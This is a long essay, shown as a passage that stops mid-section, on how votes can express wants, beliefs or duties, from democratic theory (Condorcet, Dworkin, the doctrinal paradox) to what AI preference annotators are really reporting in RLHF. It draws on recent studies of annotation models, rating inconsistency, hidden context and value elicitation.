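Wolff, quoted in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives*, says his key assumption is that people who vote morally can be wrong about what morality requires. Berndt Rasmussen (2013) goes further in *Democracy and the Common Good* and argues that mixed motives are irrelevant to the problem. Like Wolff, she takes the common good here to be whatever serves the majority, so the 12% who would gain from B but vote for A are mistaken.

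Berndt Rasmussen's argument changes the voters one at a time. If everyone votes from interest and nobody makes a mistake, B wins. Suppose one voter now votes for the common good instead, again without a mistake. If that voter was already voting for B, nothing changes. If the voter was voting for A, the vote moves to B and B's lead grows. B therefore still wins however many voters change their motive. Berndt Rasmussen also gets Wolff's 52% without mixing motives, by supposing that everyone votes from interest but a fifth of those who would gain from B wrongly think A would be better for them. She notes that Keith Graham gave a similar analysis in 1996.

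She is right that Wolff needs some voters to be mistaken, but mistakes alone wouldn't have defeated B in his election. Only 20% of his voters are wrong about the common good, so B would have won easily if everyone had voted for what they thought was the common good. B loses because another 32% correctly think B is the common good and vote for A anyway.

She also points out that her result, which covers people who vote for their own interests or the common interest, can fail when people vote for their families, from other duties, or for everyone except themselves. She defends a rule that gives people more votes the more they have at stake, which is ordinary majority rule when stakes are equal. Suppose a new road would leave Olga 10 units worse off and each of her nine neighbours 1 unit better off. Olga gets ten votes and each neighbour gets one, so if they all vote from interest, the road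 is rejected by 10 votes to 9. But if Olga thinks it would be selfish to consider herself and votes for the road, it wins by 19 to 0 and leaves the group 1 unit worse off overall.

### Votes about what other people should get

Suppose a town of eleven people can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Four want the pool because they would use it, and five want the theatre for the same reason. The other two would never use either, but they think a pool is the right thing for a town to have. The pool wins the vote six to five, although more people would use the theatre.

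The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences like those of the last two people *external* because they concern what others should get. A *personal* preference concerns what the person who holds it will enjoy. In the 1970s, Dworkin argued that a utilitarian, who wants policy to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, should count only personal preferences.

Dworkin's reason was equality. In an essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books, he distinguished giving people equal shares from treating them as equals. If one of two children is dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable, a parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine doesn't show them equal concern. A policy can leave someone worse off and still treat them as an equal, as long as it gives their loss full weight. He thought external preferences distort this weighing.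 The theatre-goers lose because other people think more highly of swimming, not because more people want to swim. This matters more when a white applicant supports a whites-only law school. He may want less competition for a place, or he may despise black people. If his contempt counts as a reason for the policy, black applicants lose out partly because others despise them.

Dworkin described this as double counting, since the swimmers' wishes count once for themselves and again through their supporters. But the two supporters have only one vote each, like everybody else. H. L. A. Hart replied that discarding their votes looks more like undercounting, which denies them the equal concern that Dworkin wanted to protect. Discarding such votes also excludes votes cast from moral conviction. A reader named Winger objected in a letter about the essay that arguments for a welfare programme, or for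 any charity, have to rely on external preferences. A rich man's vote for lower taxes would count, but his vote for unemployment benefit that he will never need would be ignored.

Some external preferences, however, are not convictions. Lovett, in *Voter Motivation*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided people into groups by which of two abstract artworks they preferred, then asked them to share out money among the other participants. They could give everyone the maximum, but they preferred to give their own group less if that meant the other group got even less. Their choices were about what other people should get, but it's hard to see any duty in them. If we count all external preferences in order to respect conscience, we also count this kind of favouritism.

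Whether to count the two supporters of the pool depends on what the vote is for. If the town wants to know which building its residents would enjoy more, the two have nothing to report. If it wants to know which building it *ought* to have, they may be the most suitable voters because, unlike the other nine, they have nothing to gain, and courts prefer jurors without a personal stake for the same reason.

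### A want or a judgement

In his 1986 thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, David Estlund argues that democratic theory should treat a vote as a statement about the common interest rather than as a preference. This claim about how to interpret votes doesn't imply that people do vote on the common interest, or that they should.

The two interpretations differ about what a voter should think when she loses. Suppose Petra votes for the theatre, but the pool wins. If she was judging what would be best for the town, the result is some evidence that she was wrong, whereas if she was reporting what she wants, it gives her no reason to want anything else. Estlund uses this difference to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Richard Wollheim. Petra seems to believe that the town should build the theatre, because she voted for it, and also that it should build the pool, because she is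 a democrat and the pool won. If her vote was a judgement, she can correct it. The thesis acknowledges that, under this solution, the minority may seem to do nothing but defer to the majority.

How much evidence a majority provides depends on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century, now known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that a question has one right answer and one wrong one, that an odd number *n* of people vote on it independently, and that each has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

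$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right, and the sum covers every case in which those *k* people are a majority. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101, and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the probabilities for the same group sizes are about 35%, 25% and 2%. When people differ in reliability, the result in a large group depends on whether their average reliability is above one half.

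The votes must also be independent. If 99 people belong to three equal parties and everyone copies their party's leader, there are effectively only three votes, and the majority is right 65% of the time instead of 98%. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), Estlund points out that parties can do better by choosing their line democratically. If each party holds its own vote and its members follow the result, the majority is right about 96% of the time. He also thinks voters can talk to one another, because information makes them more reliable so long as they don't simply defer.

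He sees a bigger problem when parties ask whether a proposal is good for *them*, because people who answer different questions don't pool their knowledge. Wolff's election is an extreme case. Suppose each of the 60% who vote on the common good has an 80% chance of correctly choosing B. Those who vote from interest have no chance of choosing it, so the average for the whole electorate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Since this is below one half, a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. B is likely to win only if the conscientious 60% are right more than five times out of six.

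### Whom to ask, what to ask and how to count

If a vote records what the voter wants, everyone the decision affects should have one. In 2006, as Berndt Rasmussen describes, about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a permanent congestion tax. Many people in the surrounding municipalities drove into the city and would have to pay the tax, and 14 of those municipalities held their own referendums. With their votes added to the city's, about 52.5% would have been against. The city's count of who wanted the tax therefore left out many of the people who would pay it. If voters had instead been judging whether the tax would be best for the region, commuters would still have had useful knowledge, but so would a traffic engineer from Oslo who would never pay it.

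A ballot's wording should match its purpose, such as "Which would you rather have?" to learn what people want or "Which would be best for the town?" to learn their judgement. If the ballot just lists a pool and a theatre, voters have to choose the question for themselves. Even conscientious voters may choose different questions if, as Lever (2016) argues in *Must We Vote for the Common Good?*, people have no general duty to vote only on the common good. She thinks a student who finds two candidates equally good for the country may vote for the one whose policies would make her degree cheaper. She also argues that citizens needn't always choose the *best* candidate for the country if others are good enough, and may give weight to personal commitments such as preserving great works of art.

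Researchers can't easily tell afterwards which question people answered. Political scientists distinguish people who vote on their own finances from people who vote on the national economy, but Lovett warns against assuming that the first group is selfish and the second altruistic. Someone may vote on the national economy because her own job depends on it.

Votes from interest should also be counted differently from votes from duty. When people vote from interest, some have more at stake than others. Berndt Rasmussen illustrates this with a pub that asks its customers three questions. A third of them desperately want to watch football instead of golf, another third strongly object to an entrance fee, and the last third are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite and outvote the group with the most at stake. Every group loses on the issue it cares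 about most, and nobody comes to the pub. Giving extra votes to people with more at stake would have prevented this.

For judgements, the extra weight should go to the more reliable voters. Suppose an engineer is right about such questions 90% of the time and five residents are each right 60% of the time, all independently. If we start from even odds, the engineer's vote multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If all five residents disagree with her, their votes multiply the odds against it by (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6. Her answer is still slightly more likely to be right, although she has lost the vote by five to one. Someone with a lot at stake may be a poor judge, so no single set of weights can suit both interests and judgements.

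### Voting on the reasons

A group can vote on the reasons for a decision, not only on the decision itself. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One*, use a case before three judges to explain what can go wrong. The defendant is legally liable if there was a valid contract *and* he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
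| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three judges vote on each issue, two find a contract and two find a breach, so the defendant is liable. If they vote on the outcome, the defendant wins two to one. The results conflict even though no judge has reasoned badly. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine connects the issues to the outcome.

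Neither method is always more accurate on factual questions. If each judge has an independent 80% chance of being right on each issue, we can calculate how often the court finds the defendant liable.

| The truth | Voting on the issues | Voting on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract and breach | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of them | 9% | 7% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the issues lets fewer liable defendants escape, while voting on the outcome holds fewer people liable by mistake. Kornhauser and Sager report that Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a general result of this kind. Choosing between the methods therefore requires a value judgement about which mistake is worse, even if the judges disagree only about facts.

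A yes-or-no vote on each premise also does not record how sure people are. In another of Kornhauser and Sager's examples, three experts must decide whether to cut car emissions drastically. They agree that the cuts are justified only if severe warming is coming and no new technology will prevent it. As with the judges, a majority accepts each premise, but only one expert accepts both and supports the cuts. Suppose she is 60% sure of each premise, and the two are independent. She should be only 36% sure of both, but a vote on the premises counts her as a full yes each time. If she is nearly certain of both, and each of the others only narrowly rejects one, voting on the premises may reflect the evidence better than voting directly on the cuts.

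But a 36% chance of disaster might be enough to justify the cuts. When the experts vote on the policy, they can consider how bad a disaster would be, which they can't do when they vote on whether each premise is true. They may also have relevant experience that neither premise covers.

Moral premises raise a further difficulty. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a community voting on whether to relax a law that restricts abortion. A third of its members support the law, a third think it violates women's equality, and a third think it violates women's autonomy. Neither group of opponents accepts the other's principle, so if the community votes on the principles separately, each principle loses two to one and the law stays, although two thirds of the members consider it unjust.

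Pettit would still give priority to the reasons. He thinks a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself to principles that support the decision and that members have had a chance to contest. This would let people hold the group to its principles later. Kornhauser and Sager reply that people can be more certain that a law is unjust than of any principle that explains why, and may revise a principle because of what it implies about a particular case. So it isn't obvious which statements are the premises. In a court, the law usually settles this, but in a legislature it may depend on the order in which motions happen to reach the floor.

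When people are only reporting what they want, their reasons may not matter. Suppose three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia votes for the bistro because she thinks its food is better, and Lisa votes for the rib restaurant for the same reason. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is nearby. Most of the friends choose by quality, and most think the rib restaurant has better food, but Kornhauser and Sager see no reason to overrule the vote for the bistro, since Jane is entitled to care about the walk.

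Wolff's election has the same structure. Most voters are guided by the common good and most think B would serve it, but most vote for A. Bovens (2006), in *The doctrinal paradox and the mixed-motivation problem*, considers the two puzzles together. If Wolff's voters were each free to choose their own grounds, as Jane was, those who voted from interest did nothing wrong. If the ballot asked for a judgement about the common good, 40% of voters answered a different question. Officials could instead ask everyone which option would benefit them and which would be best for all. B would win both counts if people answered honestly, but those who wanted A could claim that it was best for all.

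We can see what voting on reasons would do at the clinic if Fiona, Victor and Dora set its policy and any one of their reasons alone would justify silence.

| | Does hearing the odds shorten lives? | Is peace of mind worth more than knowledge? | Does a rule forbid volunteering them? | Should staff tell patients unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | Yes | No | No | No |
| Victor | No | Yes | No | No |
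| Dora | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No |

Two of the three reject each reason for staying silent, so if they voted on the reasons, staff would have to tell patients, which all three oppose. If they voted on the policy, staff would stay silent, but their unanimity is no more reassuring than the duellists'.

The clinic doesn't need to vote on all three questions. It can check the survival trial for the first and the rulebook for the third. If the trial finds no harm and the rule doesn't exist, Fiona and Dora will change their minds, and the staff will vote two to one to tell patients. If the rule does exist, Dora was right even though she was outnumbered, and a vote at the clinic can't release anyone from it.

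## What are people who rate AI answers being asked to report?

Companies that train AI models collect something like votes, in far larger numbers than a clinic would and usually without the voters' reasons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the best-known method, RLHF, into four steps. First, annotators rank answers to the same prompt. Second, if several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a program that can score any answer, to reproduce those rankings. Fourth, the developer adjusts the AI model until it tends to produce answers with high scores. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the AI model on the rankings without a separate reward model.

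In the simplest case, an annotator sees two answers and clicks on the better one. The developer learns only which answer the annotator chose.

### Three reasons for one click

Suppose Fiona, Victor and Dora take jobs as annotators. A user writes that she has just been diagnosed and asks what the treatment involves. Answer A describes the treatment. Answer B gives the same description and adds that 70% of patients are alive after five years. All three choose A.

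Victor chooses A because it is the answer he would rather read. Fiona would have liked an answer with a survival figure, but she chooses A because she believes the real figure is 50% and so thinks B is false. Dora knows that B's figure of 70% is right and thinks the user would want to know it, but she chooses A because the company's guidelines say the assistant shouldn't volunteer a prognosis.

The training data now contain three identical entries. If 70% is right, Fiona's entry is a mistake, and it trains the reward model to penalise a true statement. If the company drops its guideline, Dora's entry is out of date. Victor's entry needs no correction in either case. The developer can't tell from the clicks which entries to correct. Even a learner like Marklund and Van Roy's, which allows for people's mistaken forecasts of what comes next, wouldn't catch Fiona's mistake, because her mistake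 is about the answer in front of her.

Dora's duty has also changed since she left the clinic, where the rule governed what she said herself. As an annotator, she has a duty to her employer to apply a rule about what the assistant says. She can apply it faithfully even if she thinks the assistant would do nothing wrong by giving the figure.

Published instructions let annotators choose an answer for any of the three reasons. Coyne quotes several from 2022. OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to evaluate outputs to "ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". Victor could say that he chose the more helpful answer, Fiona the truthful one and Dora the harmless one. Anthropic mostly let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". DeepMind asked about narrower rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".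 An annotator can report whether an answer breaks a rule like that without having an opinion of the rule. If the company asked whether answer B volunteers a prognosis, Fiona, Victor and Dora would all say yes, whatever their reasons for preferring one answer to the other.

Researchers have been vague about this as well. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined papers about aligning AI with human values. They began with four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. At first they didn't plan to check whether each paper defined values, because they assumed it would. They added that question after a first reading turned up very few definitions.

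Most of the 94 papers don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample favours much-cited papers and stops in 2024, so it may not represent current work. Someone who treats Fiona's click as a value would conclude that she wants to keep survival figures from patients, when she only wants the figures to be right.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne asks why a developer should pay attention to annotators' judgements at all, and describes three possible reasons.

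On the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences". They compared applicants' judgements with their own and tended to turn down people who agreed less than 75% of the time.

On the evidence model, an annotator's judgement is a reason to believe something. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive by local standards. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work under this model. Anthropic chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

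On the authority model, annotators are a kind of "mini-legislature". Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to give them the power to decide. One of Coyne's examples is "jury learning", in which the operator of a system that labels toxic comments chooses which groups of people decide the labels, and in what proportions. This recognises that different groups are entitled to a say, but a jury has limited authority if the operator can replace its members after an unwelcome verdict.

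The choice of model affects each stage of the work. The sample questions in the table are Coyne's.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People likely to judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | A random or representative sample |
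| What to ask | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
| How to check the answers | Agreement with the designers, or among annotators | Agreement among annotators | Not by agreement, since people may really differ | Not by agreement, since people may really differ |
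| How to combine them | Usually a yes or no, treating dissent as error | Often a majority verdict | The percentage who say yes | Depends on what would be fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators call an answer offensive. If the annotators are standing in for the designers, the developer can record "offensive" and treat the other 40 as wrong about what the designers think. If they are a sample of the public, the finding is that 60% of people are offended, and recording only "offensive" discards most of the information.

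Coyne classifies answers by what a developer can do with them, while the division between value, belief and duty concerns why the annotator gave them. On the extension model, every annotator should report a belief about what the designers would choose. Dora does this when she applies the company's guideline. Victor doesn't, because he consulted his own taste, and his click matches the company's policy only by luck. If the developer wants evidence about facts, only Fiona answered the right question, but her answer is wrong.

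If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, Fiona's mistake may be part of the finding, because many other people may share it. If annotators have authority, all three are entitled to their votes, whatever their reasons. The developer can still show Fiona the survival statistics before she votes, just as the clinic's staff could tell her about the trial before asking what she wanted.

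### Mixing the models

Some of these models can be combined. If the designers want the assistant to say what is true, annotators can extend the designers' wishes by looking for the truth. A jury combines evidence and authority, because its verdict has a claim to be both accurate and binding. But Coyne thinks extension and authority are incompatible, because a developer that selects and corrects annotators to match its own views removes the independence that would give them authority.

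Coyne calls one kind of failure self-defeat. Suppose a company wants to know what the public finds offensive. Its designers think a certain answer is fine, but 60 of 100 representative annotators find it offensive. The company then removes half of those 60 for disagreeing too often with the designers. Of the 70 who remain, 40 aren't offended, so the company concludes that most of the public agrees with it. Coyne's real examples are milder. For example, Anthropic let its annotators interpret "harmless" for themselves, but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which would have brought their judgements closer to the researchers' own.

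Fragmentation happens when the instructions are so vague that annotators do different tasks, as voters might if their ballot listed a pool and a theatre but no question. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. The guess is plausible, and a developer could test it by giving two groups of annotators the same answers with different instructions.

A company can also misdescribe its method, which Coyne calls misattribution. It might present annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public after choosing and correcting them to suit itself. If the model then causes harm, some of the responsibility seems to pass to the annotators, although the company kept most of the control.

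Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. Designers can decide whether the assistant's tone is excited or neutral. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct, and a sample of the community should judge whether it's offensive to repeat a popular song's offensive words. Coyne would have a representative group decide whether the assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. This choice is surprising because that election has a winner. The group would decide only whether the assistant should take a stance, but there is a risk that it would vote to withhold a plain fact.

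With this approach, the company could ask a cancer specialist whether 70% is right, ask its policy staff whether B breaks the guideline, and ask annotators which answer they would rather receive. Fiona's mistake would no longer affect the answer about accuracy, and the company could withdraw its guideline without collecting new judgements on anything else.

Some questions mix factual beliefs with values. To judge whether an answer is harmful, an annotator has to predict its effects and decide how bad they would be. The developer must still combine the separate results to train one AI model, and Coyne leaves open how much each should count. Coyne points out that asking for a single overall comparison doesn't avoid this problem, because each annotator then combines the considerations in some unstated way. The developer could ask designers, experts or representatives to decide how much each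 result should count, but would first have to choose which of them to ask.

### Ratings that change

So far we have assumed that annotators have reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings don't reflect any real preference. They draw on decades of research in which people gave survey answers without having an opinion, or changed their answers when the wording changed. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to AI models and rated the answers on a 100-point scale.

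| Response | How it arises | Ratings one person gave to the same answer | Share of 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real view but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting in reply to "Hello" | 57% |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever seems relevant | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% |
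| Measurement artefact | The task confuses the annotator, or they don't read carefully | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt | 9% |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 2% |

These percentages apply only to cases where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues used the subject matter to sort these cases, assuming, for example, that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting.

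Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various prompts are. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same 100 people rated. In three of the pairs, the prompts differed in wording but not in meaning, yet a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

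Inconsistent annotators also tended to see less harm, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, since a developer might train a model to refuse a request based on that verdict.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so a test of consistency may favour people who see harm everywhere. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

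Testing raters for consistency also can't separate values, beliefs and duties. Suppose the company shows Fiona, Victor and Dora the same two answers a month later. If nothing has changed, all three choose A again and pass the test, although Fiona's choice still rests on a false belief and Dora's on a rule. But if Fiona has since looked up the survival figure and the company has withdrawn its guideline, Fiona and Dora both choose B, and the test counts them as inconsistent even though they have responded sensibly to new information.

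Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limitation. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will give consistent ratings that reflect real preferences, but they will be rating different things. To detect this difference, a researcher has to analyse how different groups respond to the same items or interview people about what they thought the question meant.

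### Judging an assistant

Annotators may be judging whether an answer is good *of its kind* rather than reporting their own preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of them do this. Someone who dislikes dogs can still pick out the best sheepdog at a trial, and an annotator can similarly say which answer better follows the user's instructions without wanting either. Tan and colleagues conclude that RLHF mostly trains AI models to meet standards for the role of an assistant, although developers describe it as matching human preferences.

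This describes Dora well, since she chose A as the proper answer for this company's assistant, though she would rather have given the user B. It doesn't describe Victor, who ignored the assistant's role and chose what he liked. The argument relies on what developers ask annotators to do, and when the instructions use a word like "helpful", annotators can easily slip from judging what fits the role to reporting their own taste. Annotators who do judge by the role can still make factual mistakes, and Fiona may have made hers while applying the rule that an assistant should tell the truth.

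The distinction affects how a developer should combine the answers. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most users saying yes. Counting everyone equally is a reasonable way to measure how much people would enjoy the model, but a poor way to decide whether it should generate the stories, since the copyright holders may have a claim that a majority can't override. Majority judgements of harm have a similar weakness. If most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, the reward model will learn that it is harmless.

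Tan and colleagues accept some uses of a single score. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or comfort against time. A reward model that covers only such a task can be good enough, as long as nobody expects it to work on other tasks.

A developer could defend simple comparisons more generally because they are quick and cheap, and they let people express judgements that would be hard to write down as rules. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality. If answer B were gibberish, Fiona, Victor and Dora would all reject it, and the company would gain nothing by paying them to explain why. This is a good defence when every reason favours the same answer, but it doesn't help when the choice depends on a mistake or on a rule that may change, and a developer can't always recognise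 those cases in advance. The developer could look for them inexpensively by asking for reasons on a small sample, much as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small number of items to check consistency.

Developers can save even more by having an AI model compare the answers. In one version, called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and an AI model judges which answer fits them better. Coyne notes that the principles extend the views of whoever chose them. The AI model, he adds, applies them using patterns from its training text, which may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or both. Since no annotator makes the comparison, the developer can't talk to one and correct a mistaken belief. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing annotators this way will leave people with fewer ways to contest the values in AI models.

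### What people ask for in their own words

Besides rating answers, the 1,500 participants in PRISM wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these responses by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for the truth didn't all mean the same thing. Some wanted claims with sources or the consensus of experts, while others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves. A few wanted the model to share unpopular knowledge that they thought others would censor. Careful annotators from different groups could therefore disagree about which of two answers on a controversial subject is "more truthful."

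People disagreed on other matters. About 15% of participants mentioned whether an AI model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Among the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what a model will say, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many also attached conditions, such as that a model should never sound human unless the user asks, which raters can't express by clicking on one of two answers.

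Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Someone who cares deeply about truth can still do this if they don't know which answer is true. If the developer treats the choice as a sign of what the user values, it will train the model away from what the user asked for. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

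The written answers also have weaknesses. They averaged 40 words, so they probably reflect what came to mind first. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately about which values were in them. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and they may not have mentioned things they take for granted. Still, the answers contain reasons and conditions that the ratings leave out.

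### One score for different reasons

Researchers use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data, such as who made the choice and why. According to Tan and colleagues, Siththaranjan and co-authors (2024) found that when a developer trains one reward model on many people's comparisons, the model in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how highly people rank it among the alternatives.

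Suppose five annotators compare three answers about a medicine. The warm answer is friendly but gives the wrong dose. The balanced answer is fairly friendly and gives the right dose. The blunt answer gives the right dose curtly. Three annotators miss the mistake and choose by tone, so they rank warm first, balanced second and blunt last. The other two notice it and rank balanced first, blunt second and warm last.

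| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Warm against balanced | 3 to 2 |
| Warm against blunt | 3 to 2 |
| Balanced against blunt | 5 to 0 |

The balanced answer gets 2 + 5 = 7 votes, the warm answer 3 + 3 = 6, and the blunt answer 2. A standard reward model trained on these comparisons scores the balanced answer highest. But without the blunt answer, which no annotator ranked first, the warm answer would have won by 3 votes to 2, and the AI model would have learned to give the wrong dose.

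A developer could instead use a reward model that predicts a range of scores, or one that allows for differences between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models but think they can't replace an account of what the responses mean. Here, a range of scores would show that people disagree about the warm answer, but it would make a factual disagreement about the dose look like a difference in taste. If the annotators had recorded their reasons, the developer could see that they disagreed about the dose and look it up.

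Even when all the choices come from one person, an AI model may draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain the options carefully, and who all happen to be family doctors. An assistant should learn from this to recommend any doctor who explains things well, but it may learn to recommend any family doctor instead.

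Ashkinaze and colleagues showed nine AI models a series of choices in which a user always favoured the same value together with the same surface feature, such as avoiding harm together with formal language. They then put the value and the feature in different options and asked which option the user would choose next. The models picked the one with the value 30% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised this only to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Showing 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference.

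The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The task is also deliberately extreme, because the value and the surface feature always appeared together in the examples. Both explained the user's choices equally well, like the two descriptions of Ruth, so the models' preference for the surface feature is a tendency and not strictly an error.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can distinguish values from duties. Its "deep values" include tradition and benevolence as well as six duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and making up for past wrongs. A model with a perfect score would have learned to disregard matters of style, but it might still treat Dora's obligations as things she wants.

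In a separate check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values were at stake in the options, and the models then matched options to values accurately. The researchers suggest that the difficulty is in inferring the value behind someone's choices. If so, a developer might learn more from asking annotators for their reasons than from collecting more of their choices.

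## Can public input to AI systems keep the three apart?

Suppose the clinic plans to give its patients an AI adviser and asks 100 people whether the adviser should volunteer the odds of survival or withhold them until a patient asks. Seventy say withhold and 30 say volunteer. This time the clinic also asks the 70 for their reasons. Thirty of them believe, like Fiona, that hearing the odds shortens lives. Twenty value calm above knowledge, as Victor does, and 20 think, like Dora, that a professional rule forbids volunteering a prognosis.

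These numbers are invented for illustration. We assume that each person has only one reason and would change sides if it turned out to be mistaken, so we can work out what the 100 people would choose once the facts are known.

| The facts | Tell | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the odds does harm, and the rule exists | 30 | 70 |
| Hearing the odds is harmless, but the rule exists | 60 | 40 |
| Hearing the odds does harm, but there is no such rule | 50 | 50 |
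| Hearing the odds is harmless, and there is no such rule | 80 | 20 |

The original majority survives only if both the belief and the rule hold up. The survival trial matters more than the rulebook, because a majority favours telling whenever the odds are harmless, while the absence of the rule can do no more than produce a tie. So the clinic should look at the trial first. A bare result of 70 to 30 looks decisive and gives the clinic no reason to check anything. (Voting on each reason separately wouldn't help, since no reason has more than 30 supporters.)

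In practice, people's reasons would be less clear-cut. If ten of the people who fear harm also value calm above knowledge, only 20 of them will change sides, and the second row becomes a tie. The clinic should also question the 30 who said "tell", because examining only the majority's reasons would favour the minority. Some of the 30 may believe that patients who know their odds choose better treatments, which could also be false.

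### An interview about what people attend to

Moral graph elicitation is the most developed attempt to find what underlies people's stated opinions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried it with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

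A single word such as "freedom" gives an AI model little guidance on questions like these, so Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person attends to when choosing. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and where they can talk intimately. Only the second criterion counts towards a value, because the person cherishes intimacy and would consider attending to it part of living well. On this definition, a value is a set of such criteria that a person often uses together.

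A chatbot built on GPT-4 conducts the interview. It first asks what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the chosen question. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask for a story from the participant's life or about someone they admire. Once it has a list of criteria, it checks that they aren't merely means to something else and writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and the list. The participant can ask for changes.

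People who use the same word can end up with different cards. One card about honesty, for example, is about how strong the evidence for a claim is, another is about how a listener might misread the claim, and a third is about whether the speaker's body feels at ease while saying it. A further step merges cards that express the same value. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 95% felt that the merged version represented them well.

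### Which value is wiser?

The participants then compare values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against a different concern.

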